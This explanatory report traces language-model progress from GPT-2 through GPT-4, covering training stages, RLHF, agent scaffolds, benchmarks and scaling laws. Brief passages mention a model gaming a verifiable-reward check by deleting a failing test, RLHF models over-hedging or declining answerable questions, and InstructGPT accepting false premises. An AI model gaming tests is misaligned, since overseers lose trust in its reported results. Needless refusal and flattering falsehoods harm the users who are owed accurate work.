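# How fast language models went from fluent text to planning and acting, and what drove the gains

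## What a language model is, and what counts as reasoning, planning and acting

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Software can use it to generate longer passages by adding each predicted piece to the text and running the network again. This report covers the period from 14 February 2019, when the American AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*, to late 2026. GPT-2 could continue a paragraph that someone else had started. People now give its successors whole software projects and expect working programs back. To judge how fast that happened and which changes in training caused it, we first need to know what such a model does and what would count as evidence that it reasons, plans or acts.

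### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the unfinished sentence "The program crashed because the file was", it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In made-up numbers, "missing" might get 0.45, "empty" 0.30 and "locked" 0.15, leaving 0.10 for all the other tokens combined.

Software then picks one token. It can take the likeliest, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. Say the draw gives "empty". The software appends the word and runs the model again on the longer text, and now a full stop gets, perhaps, 0.60. The two-token ending "empty." therefore had a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. For a text of k words, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a Leiden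 University textbook, write the rule as

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". A long essay comes about in the same way, through a few thousand such steps. Whether the network internally prepares for words further ahead is a question for experiments, and the procedure leaves it open.

Training runs the same calculation on texts that already exist. An algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the next token was "empty" and the network gave it a probability of 0.30, the penalty is 1.20. With a probability of 0.90, it would be only 0.11. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to reduce the penalty. The text itself contains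 the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on a large part of the internet.

Older language models predicted the next word by counting. A bigram model estimates the chance that one word follows another by dividing the number of times the pair occurs in the training text by the number of times the first word occurs. It gives any pair missing from that text a probability of zero, and it ignores everything before the last word. The transformer, the type of network behind most current models, has an "attention" mechanism that weighs all the earlier tokens in its input, so code from forty lines earlier can still change the prediction.

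The probabilities reflect what people tend to write. If most crash reports on the internet attribute the crash to a missing file, the model will give "missing" a high probability even when the file exists but is empty.

### The stages of training

An invented example illustrates the stages. Somebody asks a model to "find out why this program fails and fix it". The program, which belongs to a small shop, reads a file of the day's sales and divides their total by the number of sales to print the average. On days when the shop sells nothing, the file is empty, so the program divides by zero and crashes.

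Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, trains the model to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Pretraining produces a "base model", which continues documents. Given the shop's request, it might well produce a second complaint from another frustrated programmer, since one complaint often follows another on a help forum.

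All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with examples. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, using the same penalty as before. After this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model responds to the shop's request with something in the form of an answer. The drawback is that somebody has to produce each good response. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that it is typically easier to see whether an output is good than to create one, and the remaining stages make use of this.

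In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings. Asking a person to rate every output would be too slow, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the shop's case, raters would presumably favour a polite, clear explanation with a corrected line of code, but they might also favour one that is wrong if they do not run the program.

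For some tasks, a computer can check the model's output. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes replacing the reward model with a programmatic check, which matches answers in mathematics and runs the code in programming. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) defines this method, RL with verifiable rewards, formally. The model generates an output y for a problem x drawn from a collection, the checker assigns a reward r(x, y), and training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of r. For the shop's program, r could be 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails them. If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125, and training raises it by making attempts like the successful one more common.

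Such a reward usually arrives only once, at the end, and doesn't show which step went wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* counts it as an advantage that there is no learned reward model to game. That is fair, but the language model may still be able to game the check itself, for example by deleting a failing test.

Explanations usually give the stages in this order (pretraining, examples, ratings, checked results), but real projects follow it less strictly. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied, and RL with verifiable rewards typically starts from a model that has already been trained on the examples.

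### Four abilities, and what would show each

Producing fluent text is the least demanding of these abilities. Text is fluent if it is grammatical, coherent and stays on its subject, which can be judged just by reading it. In the invented case, a fluent reply might say that the program probably cannot find the sales file and that the owner should check the folder name. That reply is well written and plausible, but false. Fluency alone is therefore weak evidence of anything else, though it easily impresses readers.

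In this report, reasoning means producing intermediate steps that make the answer right more often. In the shop example, the steps might be that the crashes happen on Sundays, the shop is closed on Sundays, the file therefore has no entries, the number of sales is zero, and the program divides by that number. The steps a model writes out are its chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A longer chain takes more computation per answer. Computation used to run a trained model, rather than to train it, is called inference compute.

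The second half of the definition, "more often right", matters as much as the steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and explained at some length why that fitted, while a reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing correctly. The example illustrates a chain of thought, but it cannot show that the steps helped, because either system might have done better or worse on the next riddle. To show that, researchers have to compare the share of right answers with and without the steps across many problems. The length of a chain of thought isn't evidence that it helped, since chains of thought can be repetitive or irrelevant. The definition also concerns only results, so it leaves open whether the written steps are the ones that actually led the network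 to its answer.

Planning is choosing a sequence of steps to reach a goal. Reasoning about the shop's program can end with a conclusion, such as "it divides by zero". A plan for fixing the program would be to run it on Sunday's file to reproduce the crash, find the line responsible, decide what the average should be when there are no sales, change the line, then run the program again on both an empty file and a normal one. The order matters because someone who changes the line before reproducing the crash can't tell whether the change fixed it. Good evidence of planning comes from tasks where early steps affect which later steps are possible, and where we can check whether the whole sequence reaches the goal. A list of sensible-looking steps is much weaker evidence, since the internet is full of such lists and a fluent model can imitate them.

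Acting means using tools, seeing the results and correcting course. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do. But a language model only outputs tokens, so it cannot open a file by itself. Ordinary software around the model gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. Engineers call this software a harness or a scaffold, and this report uses "scaffold". An agent, in this sense, is a model running in such a loop.

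How the loop works is plain from Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's own coding agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a text with general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and runs the model on it.
2. The model's output is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command to run on the computer.
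3. If it is a tool request, the scaffold carries it out and appends the result to the text.
4. The scaffold runs the model again on the longer text, and goes on in this way until a final message comes out.

Tool use is therefore also next-token prediction. The model writes a command as it would write any other text, and the scaffold treats it as a command. In the shop's case, the model might write a command to run the program on Sunday's file. The scaffold runs it and adds the error message, with the number of the offending line, to the text from which the model predicts its next tokens. Suppose the model's first repair stops the crash but prints an average of zero for a day without sales, when a test expects the words "no sales". The scaffold adds that failure to the text too, so the model can try a second repair, which it could not do if it only gave an answer.

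The growing text must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one run. An agent can fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls on a single request. The scaffold Bolin describes then replaces the long record with a shorter substitute and continues, so the model's apparent ability to keep working on a long task comes partly from the software around it. The scaffold also includes a tool the model can use to record and update its plan, but you can tell whether the agent follows the plan only from its later actions.

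The evidence that a model has acted successfully is the state of the world afterwards. In the shop example, that means whether the program runs on an empty file, regardless of the model's final message.

These four abilities overlap in practice, and other writers divide them up differently. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats planning, searching for information and tool use as parts of a single cycle, with reasoning used to decide when to do each. That is a reasonable description of a working agent, but it is safer to judge progress on each ability separately because the evidence for one can be much stronger than for another.

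### Why the pace is hard to state

Researchers mostly measure models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions scored by the share answered correctly, or faulty programs scored by the share repaired. Comparing the scores of models from different years on the same benchmark gives an imperfect measure of the speed of progress, for several reasons.

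Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, a better model can't score much higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. It uses "stagnation" for scores that bunch together well below the ceiling, which a new kind of model may still exceed. By its index, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined show saturation.

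The index involves some judgement. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in a test with its square root, so that a few very large tests do not dominate their analysis. Suppose the best model scores 97% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 95%. With the test counted as 100 questions, the uncertainty in the two-point gap (its standard error) is about 2.8 points, so the gap counts as noise, whereas with all 10,000 counted it would be about 0.28 points and the gap would count as real. The researchers also treat the highest score so far as the ceiling, and acknowledge that this makes it hard for the index to distinguish saturation from stagnation. The ranking of benchmarks from less to more saturated is the most reliable part, because it changes little under other choices.

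As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) estimates about two years for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and roughly four for MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. A single test of this kind therefore can't cover the whole period from 2019 to 2026.

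A benchmark also can't distinguish between models that score at the bottom of its scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor GPT would both score 0%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing alone.

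Scores from different tests, such as answering law questions in 2020 and repairing software in 2026, are not directly comparable, so two models can be compared only if someone has run both on the same test. Even then, the scaffolds (the software around the models) may differ and account for part of the gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) observes that test designers also tend to pick tasks that models at the time fail. This biases comparisons with people. If the questions leak into the training data, a high score may reflect memory.

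Even if all of that were fixed, it would still be unclear how much better one model is than another, because ability has no natural unit. A rise in score from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them, yet both are five points. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how fast AI is progressing, because that requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Any claim that "progress doubled" therefore depends on the scale somebody chose. Rankings are still informative, and so is the date when the frontier, meaning the best models available at a given time, first manages a task that people care about.

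Much of the later evidence uses two such scales. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model has a stated predicted chance of success, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying working time by the same factor does not raise difficulty for models by the same amount at every length. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, whose zero and unit are set by convention, like those of the Celsius scale.

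## GPT-2 and GPT-3: fluent text from larger training runs (2019–2020)

Before GPT-2, developers usually pretrained a network on general text, then trained it again for each language task, such as answering questions about a passage, using thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested how much a network could learn about such tasks just by predicting web pages. The approach seemed promising because web pages contain completed tasks. For example, a news article quotes a Canadian politician in French and then translates the quotation, so a network that gets better at predicting such articles should also get a little better at translating.

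OpenAI's largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the training text, OpenAI collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points of approval from other users. This was a simple sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The resulting dataset had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

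GPT-2's results were uneven. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, which a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess. Earlier language models guessed 19% of the words correctly, and GPT-2 guessed 53%. On questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Its predictions were still improving when training stopped, which suggested that a longer run would help.

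OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model over concerns about malicious use and released a much smaller one. It published the full version in November 2019. Computers that wrote coherent paragraphs were new at the time, which helps explain a caution that may look odd now that anyone can download far stronger models.

### GPT-3 and its training compute

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and trained the new model on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. The rest came from two collections of books, English Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. The team sampled more heavily from the sources it considered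 better, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple rule for the training compute of such a model. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for GPT-3

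training compute ≈ 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years for this. The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism's computation, which is usually less than a tenth of the total for models like these.

OpenAI did not publish how many tokens GPT-2 was trained on, so we can only estimate how much computation its training took. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to GPT-2's size, normally on about 131 billion tokens each. If GPT-2 was trained on a similar number, its training took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, and GPT-3's took about 270 times as many. That ratio could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

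### What GPT-3 could newly do

GPT-3's main novelty was few-shot learning. The user puts some solved examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. A "zero-shot" prompt has only an instruction, and a "one-shot" prompt adds a single example.

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76% right with no examples and 86% with several. GPT-2 had often continued the passage sensibly instead of ending it, and examples make it clear that the answer is a single final word. The same format lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score by almost 20 points, so the ability to use examples seems to have come with size.

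It is hard to tell whether GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt or just recognised a task from its training data. The best evidence comes from puzzles that are rare on the internet. Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It solved 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. It almost never restored words spelled backwards, however many examples it was given.

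To test news writing, the team gave GPT-3 three real articles as examples, then the headline and subtitle of a new one. About 80 American readers per model judged whether each article came from a person or a machine. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model but only 52% of the time for GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second test, with articles of about 500 words, also came out at 52%. These results are strong evidence of fluency but little evidence of accuracy, because the readers were told not to look anything up and GPT-3 had no access to the events it was describing.

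GPT-3's limits are clearer in arithmetic, where its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit ones and 9–10% of five-digit ones. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorization does not explain the successes. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, a mistake that comes from working out a sum rather than reciting it.

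The benchmark scores may be inflated because a bug left some test questions in the training text when the team tried to remove them. Retraining would have cost too much, but the team later checked and found little effect on most scores.

GPT-3 was far from expert on ordinary exam questions. It scored 43.9% on MMLU, a collection of questions from many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Kaliaperumal reports that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and that o1 reached 91.8% in 2024, slightly above the estimate for human experts.

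### The scaling laws and their correction

A pattern in smaller models had given OpenAI a reason to expect that a run of this size would pay off. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss, which is the average penalty per token on text outside the training set. Across models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, it fell along a power law. With training compute C spent as well as possible,

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

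where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times. These are poor returns, but predictable ones. Brown and colleagues found that the GPT-3 models continued the curve for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

The law implied that developers should put most of any extra compute into model size, because larger models learn more from each token. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other companies roughly followed this advice. By early 2022 their largest model had 530 billion parameters, yet most of their models had still been trained on about 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3.

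The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, varying size and amount of text separately, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of a finite network and the third the cost of a finite amount of text. Compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a developer can reduce one cost only by raising the other. The best balance is to let both grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two.

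The DeepMind team tested this against Gopher, an earlier model from the company. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
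| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Natural Questions (facts, no documents) | 28.2% | 35.5% |

Chinchilla also needed less computing power to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size. The comparison is limited to one pair of models, and other differences may have affected the result. Chinchilla used a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of texts, and its training data was four times as large, so it was more likely to include test questions. But Chinchilla improved on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and the direction of the gain matches the prediction from the smaller experiments.

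Part of the earlier error came from how Kaplan's team measured short runs. Developers normally shrink the weight adjustments towards the end of training, which lowers the final loss. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the earlier study used one long schedule of adjustments for every model and read off losses partway through, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) identifies another cause. Kaplan's team didn't count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. Applying Chinchilla's formula only to small models, without counting those parameters, gives almost exactly the old advice.

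The new law needed a correction as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's two other methods and Chinchilla itself. It turned out that the fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit gives about 20 again:

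L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

For GPT-3, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.13. By this formula, about two-thirds of the loss that OpenAI could have removed came from too little training text.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this hardly changes the ratio. The exact formula for predicting loss is less settled. On one large collection of training runs, the alternative in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third as much error as Chinchilla's formula when predicting the loss of models larger than those used to fit it.

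### Whether abilities appear suddenly

OpenAI could not have predicted from any of these formulas that GPT-3 would add three-digit numbers. The loss they predict is an average over all tokens, and very few tokens are the answers to sums. If one token in 100,000 is such an answer, and a model learns arithmetic so well that its loss on those tokens drops from 3 to zero, its average loss falls by only 0.00003.

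A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in benchmark scores. Besiroglu's version of the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of little more than 1%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Experienced forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021, 73 of them predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

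Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't, so that extrapolating from small models' scores would not predict it. They listed dozens of cases, including GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic, which improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Asking a model to write out a chain of thought helped only from about 10²³ operations, and below that it made no difference or lowered scores.

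Even when scores on a task stay flat as models grow, a still larger model may do better. One example is the Word in Context test, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested a model that reads in both directions. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters and the same left-to-right design, beat chance simply because it was larger.

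In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many such jumps are a "mirage" produced by how researchers score the tests. In an invented example, four models, each larger than the last, solve addition problems with five-digit answers. The chance of getting any one digit right, p, rises in equal steps from one model to the next, and for simplicity the digits are independent. The test gives a point only if all five digits are right, so the score is p⁵.

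| Chance of each digit being right (p) | Average digits right, out of five | Whole answer right (p⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3% |
| 0.65 | 3.25 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

The middle column rises steadily. The last one stays low and then shoots up, although nothing sudden has happened to the models.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer was already rising while their scores stayed flat. They objected that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get entirely right. But multiple choice has a threshold too, which weakens the objection. The probability of the right option can rise for a long time before it exceeds that of the other options.

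GPT-3's results suggest that the scoring is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-3 scored 80% on three-digit sums, which is what it would have scored if it had got each digit right 93% of the time. The same accuracy per digit would give about 69% on five-digit sums, but GPT-3 got 9–10%. Its accuracy on each digit must have dropped as the numbers got longer, presumably because there was more to carry.

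Later work found cases where the change itself may be abrupt. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents an artificial task, following a trail of information, that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but not that arithmetic or exam questions have one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that involves both abrupt and smooth change. Models trained identically except for their random starting values can split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it. The chance of landing in the first group changes smoothly with size. Since a company trains its largest model once, it sees only one result and may mistake luck for a threshold. The evidence comes from small models and partly reset larger ones, because repeating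 a full-sized run many times would cost too much.

The dispute is partly about what "sudden" refers to. The mirage argument is right that the underlying probabilities often improve gradually. But users mostly care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a program runs, and they can't predict from a smooth loss curve when a model will achieve them.

### Larger runs or better methods

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is an unusually clear example of progress from scale, since the design barely changed while training compute grew a few hundredfold. The training text was also better filtered, which probably helped. By contrast, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute by training a smaller model on more text. Researchers call gains like Chinchilla's algorithmic progress, and measure them by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss.

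Kaliaperumal finds that a million input tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 with a much stronger budget model in 2026. Cheaper chips and competition between companies also contributed to that fall, so prices are a poor guide to improvements in the models themselves.

At GPT-3's scale, the Chinchilla formula with Besiroglu's constants predicts that a model with 20 tokens per parameter would reach GPT-3's predicted loss with about 1.6 times less compute. If OpenAI had increased its compute budget a hundredfold and followed Kaplan's advice, it would have trained a 5-trillion-parameter model on only a trillion tokens. A balanced model could have matched it with almost five times less compute. That figure extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, but developers with more compute clearly waste more of it by dividing it badly between parameters and data.

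Other methods may become less useful with scale. Some networks save computation by using only part of their parameters for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which this advantage shrank as the networks grew. They add that that work may have underestimated the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens.

Developers still find savings of this kind. Kaliaperumal reports a 2.5-fold gain in "scaling efficiency" from changes to the design of Kimi K3, a model the company Moonshot released in July 2026. Such a figure needs a stated amount of compute, because a method's savings can grow or shrink as runs get larger. Estimates based on pretraining loss also leave out gains from training the pretrained model further, which account for much of the progress after GPT-3.

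## InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4: models that follow instructions (2022–2023)

GPT-3 could write a news article that readers could hardly tell from a journalist's, but it was awkward to use because it only continued text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained further to do what users ask. When OpenAI asked both models to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 replied with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT started telling the story.

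GPT-3's reply was a reasonable prediction, since lines like that often appear in lists of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from carrying out a task for a user.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives other examples. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 proposed three other stories to write. Asked what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice answers and chose none of them. The researchers picked these requests to show the problem. GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time, so it often had the ability, but users couldn't rely on it.

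### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors. Most of the requests they worked on came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. For the first version, the contractors wrote the requests themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. Training then had three steps.

The first was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which were good responses that the contractors wrote to about 13,000 requests. After one pass through this data, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a sign to stop. The team still trained it for 16 passes because people's ratings of its responses kept improving, so prediction loss, the measure behind the scaling laws, was a poor guide to how useful the model was.

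In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. Ranking is efficient, since four responses give 6 pairs to compare and nine give 36. The team used the pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which gives each response a score r. For each pair, the penalty is

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

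Here r_w is the score of the response the contractor preferred, and r_l is the score of the other. The function σ turns the difference r_w − r_l into a probability that a contractor would prefer the first response.

Suppose a contractor compares two responses to a prompt about the Moon landing and prefers a short story about astronauts to a list of further requests. An untrained reward model might score the story 0.5 and the list 1.5. The difference is −1, so the model gives the contractor's choice a probability of σ(−1) = 0.27, and the penalty is 1.31. Training raises the story's score and lowers the list's. Once the scores have swapped, the probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability or the penalty, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

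The finished reward model predicted the choices of contractors it had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, about 73%.

The third step was reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It used 31,000 requests, for which nobody had to write or rank anything. The reward included a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of the first step:

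reward = r(x, y) − β ln( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

where x is the request, y the response, and β a number that sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on responses similar to those the contractors ranked. Without it, the language model could drift towards odd text that scores well and that no person would like. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made some response a thousand times likelier than it was at the start. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the penalty is 0.69. A raw score of 1.5 then counts as 0.81, less than a response that scores 1.0 and is as likely as before.

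This training lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation from French, a decline the researchers call an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

### What the contractors preferred

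The team tested the models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors compared each model's responses with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had gone through only the first training step. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better against this baseline than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for these requests the extra training helped more than making the model over 100 times larger.

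Contractors preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Part of that margin came from GPT-3 failing to treat the prompt as a request. Two of the researchers therefore spent an hour each looking for the best text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would follow it. With the best text they found, contractors still preferred InstructGPT's response 71% of the time.

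People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues hired this second group to check whether the model had simply learned the tastes of its original judges. The result also held, with little change, on requests that customers had originally written for GPT-3.

People preferred the small model's responses, but that doesn't mean it knew more than the large one. About 57% of the requests asked for new text or ideas, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. A small model can write an acceptable birthday greeting, and that counts as much in the comparison as answering a question correctly.

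People's preference for a response is also a weak check on whether it is true. On tasks like summarising, where everything in the response should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The larger InstructGPT models also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. But the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which beat GPT-3 in the headline result, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an ordinary GPT-3 of the same size.

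Some faults seem to come from the ratings. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. They suspect it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories and attributed them to experts.

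### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website for talking with a model, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI trained the model in nearly the same way as InstructGPT, except that people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. It started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) describes another GPT-3.5 model for developers, which OpenAI had announced that Monday and had also trained with RLHF. InstructGPT had been the default for developers since January. The underlying model was most of a year old, and the training method older still, when progress seemed to the public to jump in the last weeks of 2022.

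ChatGPT often wrote plausible answers that were wrong. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. The model was also wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

### Whether RLHF added ability

In January 2022, OpenAI argued that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it was unlikely to have taught the model major new abilities. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

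The argument isn't decisive, because a small amount of training could still matter a great deal. InstructGPT's behaviour outside its training data is better evidence. Over 96% of that data was in English, yet the model could often follow requests in other languages. It also answered questions about code, which were rare in the data. The contractors can't have taught it French. More likely, GPT-3 had already learned French from the web, and the extra training taught it to answer requests.

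OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

That is close to no effect. But the test suits a model without RLHF, because the prompts included worked examples of how to respond and the model only had to choose an option. Such an exam measures knowledge and short reasoning well, but could easily miss an improvement in writing a long report. RLHF did raise GPT-4's scores on measures of factuality.

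RLHF also made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable. Before RLHF, the model was well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gave a probability of 80% were right. RLHF rewards responses that people like, and nothing in that reward keeps the model's probabilities accurate.

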